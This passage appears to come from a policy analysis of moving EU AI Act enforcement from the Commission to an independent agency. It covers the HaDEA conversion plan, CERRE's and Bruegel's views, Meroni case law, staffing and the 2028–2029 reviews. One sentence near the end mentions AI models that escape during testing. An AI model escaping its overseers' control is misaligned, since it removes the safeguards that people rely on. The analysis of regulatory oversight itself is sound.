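Zenner and Koomen propose setting up a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2027. It would bring together the EU bodies for data protection, online platforms, digital markets, AI (represented by the AI Board), cybersecurity, telecoms and competition. The Commission would chair the forum without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor would provide the secretariat. Lawmakers would create the forum by amending existing laws, alongside a review of EU digital rules that the Commission plans for early 2027.

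The model is a British forum in which four regulators publish a joint work plan every year. A European version could help the AI Office and the Digital Services Act teams agree on issues such as how to handle deepfakes. But it would have no binding powers, as Zenner and Koomen acknowledge, so it could not make the Office test an AI model. They see it mainly as a way to build trust between regulators before the second step.

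### The second step: turning HaDEA into an enforcer

The second step, in the 2028–2034 budget, would turn HaDEA, the executive agency that manages many of the EU's digital research grants, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The new agency would enforce the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act against the largest companies. It would also take some cross-border data cases where national regulators had failed.

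Zenner and Koomen chose HaDEA because few people would oppose changing it. The EU reshuffles its executive agencies with every long-term budget, and HaDEA already has premises, personnel procedures and an accounting system. Its grant programmes would go to other executive agencies, which is essential because an agency that fined AI developers while paying out AI grants would have much the same conflict of interest as DG CONNECT.

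The paper says its plan needs "no new EU agency" and no separate legislative proposal, which is hard to reconcile with its own explanation of the law. Executive agencies may manage EU programmes but may not enforce rules against private companies. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to pass a founding act turning HaDEA into a different type of agency, and amend the AI Act and several other laws to transfer the Commission's powers. HaDEA would contribute mostly its building and administration.

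The long-term budget could still make the change easier, because governments will be reorganising EU bodies anyway. Koomen told Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, that the next opportunity after this one "will only come in seven years". The article adds that Brussels and national capitals have strongly opposed similar ideas in the past, partly to avoid giving up powers and partly because of the cost.

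### Who would run the agency

An executive board modelled on AMLA's, with a chair and five full-time members, would decide on infringements and fines. No two of the five could come from the same member state. The Commission would have a seat but no vote. The board would appoint an executive director to handle daily management.

The Commission would propose candidates for chair, Parliament would have to approve one, and the Council would appoint them. The chair would serve a five-year term, renewable once, and could lose the post early only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting its conditions. Candidates would need at least six years in a related national leadership position. Anyone holding a political mandate, or a Commission post at head-of-unit level or above, could not apply. This would exclude Sioli and Viola, but also the heads of the two units that enforce the AI Act, who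 know the cases best.

The renewable term is a weak point. If reappointment follows the same procedure, a chair who wants a second term needs the Commission to propose it, so a case that embarrasses the Commission in the fourth year could hurt the chair's chances of reappointment. A single longer term would avoid this.

### Deadlines and appeals

Zenner and Koomen want a legal deadline for every stage, from opening a case to the final decision. Their model is the 12-to-15-month time limit that the EU introduced in 2025 for cross-border data protection cases. If the agency missed a deadline, it would have to notify an independent oversight board. If the delay continued, the matter would go to the agency's Board of Appeal, which could set a binding completion date or, if the delay was unjustified, refer the case to the EU's General Court.

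In the earlier hypothetical hospital hack, the software firm complained in January 2027 and the fine came in June 2028. A 15-month limit running from the complaint would have expired in April 2028, so somebody outside the team would find out if a case handler left the case untouched for two years. However, the agency would open cases on its own initiative or after a referral from the Commission or a national authority. The plan does not list complaints from companies or users as a trigger, so the software firm might first have to persuade a national authority to refer its case.

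Under the proposal, a company could challenge a decision before the Board of Appeal, then the General Court and finally the Court of Justice. That is one more stage than for a Commission fine today. A specialised chamber of the General Court is intended to save time. The proposal cites Google's appeal in the Google Shopping case, which lasted more than seven years.

### Who would pay

The agency would have its own budget lines, which the Commission could not cut by itself, and would charge the companies it supervises. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms already pay the Commission a fee, which Zenner and Koomen put at 0.05% of worldwide net income. Their proposal would redirect that money to the agency and add similar fees to digital laws that lack them.

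A fee of 0.05% of net income would work badly for AI developers that make losses, because a young company could have one of the most dangerous models on the market and pay nothing. If an official costs €150,000 a year, ten would cost €1.5 million, and a developer would need a net income of €3 billion for its fee to cover them. A fee based on turnover or on the computing power used in training would be more reliable. Portugal prefers to fund its national regulator's AI supervision mostly with public money.

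### What would stay with the Commission

The Commission would keep the power to decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules. For AI, it would designate the general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the agency would then investigate, inspect and fine their providers. The AI Office's two enforcement units would move to the agency, except for staff who work on policy or designation. The units that fund or promote AI would presumably stay in DG CONNECT.

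The stated reasons for this split are political, and the split is meant to keep technical decisions separate from decisions about the scope of the rules. But DG CONNECT could treat equally risky French and Californian models differently when deciding which belong in the stricter class, and the agency could not correct this by itself. The problem is smaller for models above the computing threshold.

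### Ten staff for every company

Zenner and Koomen calculate the agency's size from AMLA's ratio of ten staff per supervised company. They apply this ratio separately to four areas of work.

| Area | Companies | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Markets Act | 7 | 70 |
| Safety of very large platforms | 17–18 | 180 |
| AI models and data | 10–14 | 140 |
| Democratic integrity, such as the protection of elections | 7–8 | 80 |
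| Total | 41–47 | 470 |

The staff numbers are the higher estimate in each row. The lower estimates add up to 410, so the proposed range of 450 to 500 leaves some room for growth. Many companies appear in several rows, and only about 20 to 24 separate companies are covered. The agency would have roughly 20 staff for each company, and 40 for a company that appears in all four rows.

About 350 people would come from the Commission's enforcement teams and another 100 to 150 from national authorities, civil society and industry. Those two groups add up to 450 to 500, which leaves no places for HaDEA's current staff. The 350 is a planned figure, and if the Commission has not filled those posts by 2028, the agency will have to recruit more people itself.

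The agency would have 140 staff for AI models and data, which happens to be the AI Office's current total. All 140 would enforce rules, while not all of the Office's staff do. But some of the 140 would work on data protection and cloud services, and the plan does not give a breakdown.

A better comparison is with the roughly 40 people in AI Safety. For 10 to 14 companies, that is three or four people per company, rising to about six to eight if the Office fills the 40 or so contract posts planned for 2027. Counting the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance would raise both figures, but the Commission does not appear to have published their number. The Office could therefore come fairly close to the plan's ratio without a new agency, as long as the new recruits work on models rather than on chatbots and platforms.

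The number of companies is the least certain part of the calculation. The Office sent its first requests to more than 30 model providers. At ten staff per provider, supervising 30 would take 300 people for AI models alone, and the agency's total would rise from 470 to 630. Most of the smaller providers would need far fewer than ten, since dealing with a missing summary of training data takes much less work than testing a model for biological weapons risks. The ratio was designed for banks and is at best a starting point, and the number of models each company releases may matter more than the number of companies.

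### The third step: treaty change

Finally, Zenner and Koomen would change the EU Treaties to give independent enforcers a firmer legal basis. These enforcers would be the Digital Enforcement Agency, a stronger cybersecurity agency, a telecoms regulator with real enforcement powers and a separate competition authority.

Treaty change needs the agreement of all 27 governments and ratification in every member state, and the authors call its chances uncertain. They also argue that none of their steps is enough on its own. If the third step never happens, the agency will have strong powers and little Commission oversight under treaties not written for such a body. The authors admit that their design reduces this tension but doesn't remove it. Even before any treaty change, the Meroni doctrine would require the agency's powers to be narrow enough to survive a court challenge.

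### CERRE's two-tier system

In November 2025, de Streel and Meyers proposed a European Digital Agency at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are companies, regulators and universities. They developed the idea in more detail in June 2026. They present it as the more radical of two options, the other being closer cooperation between existing regulators.

The agency could take over the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. National digital regulators would handle complaints, check that companies follow the agency's decisions and supervise smaller firms. The design borrows from the European Central Bank, which supervises large banks together with national authorities. CERRE would build the agency from two existing EU bodies, the boards of national regulators for the Digital Services Act and for telecoms.

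The agency would have a small executive board of full-time members, whom governments would appoint and Parliament would confirm. The heads of national digital regulators would form a second board and take part in important decisions. Their role is the proposal's main weakness as a remedy for favouritism towards national companies, and ESMA's board has the same drawback. Although they would act in a personal capacity, a French regulator who has to return to Paris might find it hard to vote for a fine against Mistral.

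Supervised companies would also sit on a stakeholders' committee with their competitors and users. CERRE gives no estimate of staff or costs. It recognises that an independent regulator could end up making political choices, and wants governments and Parliament to have a legitimate way to set the regulator's priorities without interfering in individual cases.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the June paper appeared. Microsoft provides AI models, so the proposed agency would probably supervise it. CERRE states that the companies bear no responsibility for the content. Their support doesn't make the argument wrong, and large companies have a legitimate interest in predictable enforcement, but they might also welcome an additional board of appeal out of self-interest.

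### Parliament's AI observatory

On 12 November 2026, Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that proposes a "European Parliament AI observatory". The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) describes the observatory as an administrative unit that would support Parliament's committees. It would assess how AI laws work once they are in force, and study how AI affects democracy and the balance of power between the EU institutions. Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes that the resolution is not binding.

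According to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), the proposal came from the Committee on Constitutional Affairs, where Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek conservative, was in charge of the report. When the committee invited national parliaments to discuss the idea in April 2026, the European Parliament listed it under "horizontal parliamentary cooperation", not under enforcement.

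The observatory would scrutinise the Commission, not replace the AI Office. As described, it would have no power to demand documents from a developer, test a model or impose a fine. If its staff found that the Office had evaluated eight American models in 2027 and no European ones, members could question Virkkunen at a hearing or raise the matter when they vote on the budget, but they could not order an evaluation of a European model.

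Such a unit could still help members ask the Commission better questions. Its main weakness is the lack of new funding. The resolution describes the observatory as "budget-neutral", so Parliament would have to take its staff from other work. A few generalists would struggle to judge whether the Office had a good technical reason for dropping a case.

The *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), addressed to the leaders of Parliament's political groups, asked for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. The committee could scrutinise the AI Office in regular hearings, which would keep members better informed between crises, but it would have no more power over an AI company than the observatory.

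## Could enforcement be moved out of the Commission, and would it help now?

EU law would probably let an agency investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, as long as the Commission kept the choices closest to policy, such as setting the criteria for systemic risk. But a new agency could hardly reach full strength before the early 2030s, so it would not help with the AI Office's current cases. The Commission could separate enforcement from promotion within months and without a new law, though it could reverse that just as quickly.

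### The Meroni doctrine and how the courts loosened it

The legal limit comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won.

The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because judges can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the other body could carry out "actual economic policy" (quoted in Patrin, 2021). Simoncini (2025) explains that the rule protects the balance of powers the Treaties set up between the institutions. In the 1981 Romano case, the Court added that agencies cannot receive regulatory powers.

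The Court relaxed both rules in 2014, after the United Kingdom challenged a law that let ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, restrict short selling (selling shares one does not own in the hope that the price will fall). The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014) lists the conditions that persuaded the judges. ESMA could step in only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review each measure at least every three months. The judges also accepted that agencies may adopt general measures, and that Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the usual legal basis for single-market laws, was suitable for this one. The AI Act rests largely on the same article.

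A more recent case concerned ABLV, a Latvian bank that collapsed in 2018. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had decided not to put the bank through "resolution", an orderly restructuring. Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine*, written before the judgment, explained that the question was whether the agency could decide this without the Commission's approval. The Court dismissed the bank's appeal in December 2025 (MLex, *ABLV loses ECJ appeal over Single Resolution Board's no-resolution decision*, 2025). The Board welcomed the ruling as confirmation that it can make such decisions without another institution's endorsement.

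The agency does need the Commission's endorsement to restructure a bank, a decision that involves much more discretion. In *Case C‑791/23 P* (2025), brought by the Russian bank Sberbank, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the agency's restructuring scheme as a preparatory step that the bank could not challenge separately.

AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority, is the newest precedent. Parliament and the Council gave it the power to supervise 40 financial groups directly, issue binding decisions and impose fines. Bruegel takes this as confirmation that EU law now allows substantial delegation, but it shows only that lawmakers think so. The courts have yet to review an AMLA fine, because the authority is not expected to be fully operational until around mid-2028. ESMA is a better-tested example because it already fines credit rating agencies, under a law that lists the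 infringements and sets a range for each fine.

Simoncini argues that all this has eroded the Meroni doctrine. Zenner and Koomen cite her objection that judges have approved a constitutional change that voters and governments never properly chose. They think the agency they propose would be lawful, but they concede that Article 114 was not designed for permanent supervisors.

### Which AI Act powers could an agency take?

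The table applies these rulings to the main powers over general-purpose models. The right-hand column is a judgement, since no court has ruled on an AI agency.

| Power | Discretion involved | Could an agency have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the criteria for systemic risk | Wide | No |
| Classifying a particular model | Little above the computing threshold, wide below it | Above the threshold, probably; below it, only as a recommendation |
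| Requesting documents and testing models | Little | Yes |
| Judging whether a company's risk measures suffice | Considerable | Yes, if the law or the Commission sets criteria |
| Restricting or recalling a model | Wide, with large economic effects | Only under strict conditions |
| Imposing fines | Moderate | Yes, ideally with a more detailed scale |

The Commission changes the criteria for systemic risk through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that only the Commission can adopt under the Treaties. An agency could publicly recommend classifying a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the Commission could be required to explain any refusal. That would make it harder for the Commission to treat equally risky models differently.

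Judging a company's risk measures is harder to delegate. The AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not say how much risk is acceptable, so whoever decides the first case will influence what every other developer does. Bruegel warns that an agency would breach the Meroni doctrine if its decisions set precedents that amounted to rulemaking. Under Bruegel's plan for a Digital Services Act agency, the Commission would have the final word on broad principles, and the agency would define technical measurements and audit standards. For AI, the Commission could decide that a model must not give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the agency could decide which tests a model has to pass.

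Recalling a model comes closest to economic policy, because thousands of businesses may depend on it. Lawmakers could copy the short-selling rules and allow only temporary restrictions, as a last resort. They could also require the Commission's endorsement, as the rules for failing banks do, but then the College of Commissioners would again control the decision most exposed to political pressure.

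The AI Act's frequent use of "may" also makes delegation harder. According to Agence Europe, the Council presidency made it optional for the Office to open proceedings about chatbots and platforms. This gave the enforcer more of the discretion that Meroni restricts. If the Act required the enforcer to act after a finding of non-compliance and set a scale of fines like ESMA's, the powers would be easier to transfer and a dropped case would be easier to challenge.

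### Why Bruegel says "not yet" for AI

Bruegel says enforcement should move to an agency only if the move would make enforcement more effective and is legally and technically feasible. Of the three laws it examined, it thinks only the Digital Services Act meets both conditions for now.

Bruegel objects to an AI agency mainly on non-legal grounds. It sees a lower risk of breaching the Meroni doctrine than with the Digital Markets Act, because the AI Act is largely product regulation and checking products against standards involves little discretion. That is true of a provider's duty to keep documents but less so of systemic risk, where the same brief describes the assessment of risk measures as complex and possibly subjective. Bruegel's newsletter *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), published a few days earlier, mentioned "legal hurdles" for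 both laws without distinguishing between them.

The main objection to moving enforcement to an agency is that the rules are still changing. Lawmakers hurriedly added the provisions on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before all of it applied. Bruegel argues that while the law is changing this fast, the Commission needs people with enforcement experience to help write it. An agency might also be left out when the Commission drafts a law that matters more to the market than any single case.

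By contrast, Bruegel expects the obligations in the Digital Services Act to stay much the same, while guidelines and codes make them more precise. The Act also faces the greatest political pressure. In July 2025 the staff of the US House Judiciary Committee called it a "foreign censorship threat", and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it.

Bruegel does not say how stable the AI rules would have to become for an agency to make sense. If it means that the technology must stop surprising lawmakers, the right time may never come. The Commission can also draw on expertise outside its own departments. The European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki, which Bruegel cites as an example of how to set up an agency with Commission staff, advises the Commission on chemicals rules. But AI safety engineers are scarcer than chemists, so losing them to an agency would hurt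 the Commission more.

The Digital Omnibus has since complicated Bruegel's recommendation to move only the Digital Services Act. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), giving the Commission power over AI in very large platforms should help it enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act coherently. Checks on such AI start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. If a separate agency enforced only the Digital Services Act, it would examine X's risk assessment while the AI Office examined Grok. Keeping both tasks in the Commission does not guarantee close cooperation either, because the same recitals let officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

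### Will the rules have settled by 2028?

Zenner and Koomen reply that an agency would arrive with the EU's 2028–2034 budget, when the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years. The Commission would also keep making policy and designating models. Their timing is roughly right for general-purpose models. In January 2028, providers' duties will have applied for 29 months and the Commission's enforcement powers for 17 months. The rest of the Act will have applied for much less time, partly because of the 2026 amendments.

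| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Early 2027 | The Commission plans a wider review of EU digital rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin |
| January 2028 | The new long-term budget begins |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products begin |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

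From December 2027, the AI Office will supervise some high-risk systems that companies build on their own models. It will receive reports of serious incidents with these systems and be responsible for assessing some of the systems before they go on sale, although outside certification bodies will carry out the tests. An agency that took over in January 2028 would inherit this work one month after it began.

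The 2026 amendments left the chapter on general-purpose models largely unchanged, which supports Zenner and Koomen's argument. But lawmakers may reopen the chapter soon, because the break-in at Hugging Face raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Closing any gap could require the kind of expert drafting that Bruegel wants to keep in the Commission.

Zenner and Koomen's reply becomes stronger if their timetable slips. No agency will be ready to take over in January 2028, and the rules on models will have had more time to settle by the time one is ready.

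### What would an agency cost?

Bruegel expects that setting up a Digital Services Act agency would take three to four years, based on the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), not counting the time needed to pass the law. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, and Parliament and the Council took almost three years to adopt its founding regulation. AMLA will have taken about seven years to go from proposal to full operation. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in early 2027 would be fully operational in early 2034, the last year of the new budget.

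Converting HaDEA, as Zenner and Koomen propose, might save some months, but it would not speed up the negotiations or the search for engineers. In the meantime, the AI Office would have to recruit for teams that everyone knew would move.

Moving enforcement to a separate agency would split the staff who understand AI models, because the Commission would still need some of them to classify models and write laws. If the Commission kept 10 of the roughly 40 people in AI Safety, the agency would start with 30. The agency could lend staff to the Commission, but that would bring back some of the closeness the move was meant to end.

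Some governments are reluctant to move enforcement out of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen report that Ireland has protected its role as host to most of the large American platforms, and that Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities. Governments that want a smaller EU budget would object to the cost. Smaller member states may be more open to the idea because they cannot enforce every digital law themselves.

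The Commission could also block an agency by doing nothing, since only it can formally propose one. During negotiations on the Digital Services Act, Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether an existing or new authority could handle enforcement. According to Bruegel, the Commission did not carry out that assessment.

**Lobbying and appointments.** Companies would lobby a separate agency too. In the American banking study discussed earlier, lobbying was associated with weaker enforcement even at independent agencies. An AI agency would also rely on outside experts who may have worked for the companies it supervises. Zenner and Koomen would make these experts disclose their clients and wait before advising on matters involving a former client.

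Governments could try to influence who runs the agency. In 2019 Romania opposed the appointment of its own former anti-corruption prosecutor as European chief prosecutor, although she got the job. Zenner and Koomen also point to Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. A poor choice could do more lasting damage at an agency than in the Commission, because the rules that protect an agency's chair from dismissal would make a weak chair harder to remove.

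If enforcement moved to an agency outside the Commission, the first company to receive a large fine would probably sue, arguing that the agency had no right to impose it. The agency might win, but other companies would have a reason to delay compliance until the Court had ruled.

### What could the Commission change by itself?

The AI Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission can reorganise it without Parliament or the Council.

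| Option | Who decides | Likely time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published internal barriers | Commission | Months | Managers may still have both tasks |
| Separate enforcement and industrial-policy teams | Commission | Months | The same commissioner may oversee both |
| Another directorate-general | Commission | Up to about a year | Separates AI enforcement from related teams |
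| Agency | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About seven years at AMLA's pace | Arrives too late for current cases |

The times for the Commission's own options are estimates. The easiest option is to publish rules on who may see an enforcement file, who may comment on it and who settles disputes. EU law already requires something similar of national authorities that deal with failing banks. Poland's Bank Guarantee Fund both restructures such banks and guarantees deposits, so one task could affect how it performs the other. In December 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority with several functions must protect its restructuring decisions from external influence, according to Agence Europe's *Banking resolution, Court of Justice interprets EU rules on independence*. The directive behind that case requires separate reporting lines and published internal rules. It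 does not apply to the Commission, but the Commission could hold the AI Office to the same standard.

De Streel and Meyers would go further and give the Commission separate teams for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. The AI Office already has separate units, so this would change little unless the enforcers also got a director who was not responsible for AI investment. Splitting enforcement from legislation would also weaken the link between them that Bruegel wants to preserve. For AI, the Commission could keep legislation and enforcement together and move only the funding and promotion units out of the Office.

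Moving the enforcers to another directorate-general would take them out of Viola's department, and out of Virkkunen's portfolio if a different commissioner oversaw that directorate-general. The competition department has the most experience with large cases but is short of staff. The department for justice and consumers, which handles product safety, has less at stake in the success of European AI companies, but it would have to build technical knowledge. Either move would also separate the AI Office from the Digital Services Act team, just after the Omnibus linked their work on platforms.

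None of these changes would remove trade pressure on the College, but they could address DG CONNECT's own conflict of interest while the Office handles its first cases. If they failed, that would also help in judging whether to create an agency.

### The reviews due in 2028 and 2029

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the Office's future more than once. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists the deadlines, and the Omnibus did not change them.

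By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the Office functions, whether it has enough powers, and whether it needs an "upgrade" and more resources. By 2 August 2029 the Commission must assess the structure of enforcement and whether an EU agency is needed "to resolve any identified shortcomings". By August 2031 it must assess enforcement again and, if appropriate, the need for an agency. It has to propose changes to the law only "where appropriate".

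The 2029 report must be public. The 2028 report on the Office must go to Parliament and the Council, but the article does not require it to be published.

The Commission will be judging its own work in both reports, and it might lose some of its powers if it answers honestly in 2029. De Streel and Meyers see a similar problem in its 2020 and 2024 reviews of the EU's data protection law, which they say played down the law's harm to innovation. The Commission must take account of the positions of Parliament, the Council, the AI Board and other relevant bodies, so an independent audit published in time would be hard to ignore.

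The Act sets no measures for judging the AI Office. The 2028 reports on the wider system must examine the resources of national authorities and the fines that member states impose, but the Act requires nothing comparable for the Office. A useful evaluation would need at least the number of models tested, how long each case took, the number of vacant posts and the cases in which officials lacked a power they needed. It could show, for example, whether investigators missed evidence because the rules on models do not let them search a company's offices.

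The 2029 assessment also needs evidence of why cases are slow. If the cause is ten vacant engineering posts, the Office needs engineers, and an agency would have to recruit them too. An agency becomes a plausible remedy if internal records show that finished cases stalled with a director-general, a commissioner or the College for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The Commission would have to start keeping such records well before 2029.

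Both reviews may come at awkward times. Officials will probably have to collect much of their evidence for the report due by August 2028 when the enforcement powers are about 18 months old. The first fine under the Digital Services Act took longer than that. The 2029 deadline falls about two months after the next European elections, when von der Leyen's Commission will be near the end of its term, so its successor may well decide whether to propose an agency.
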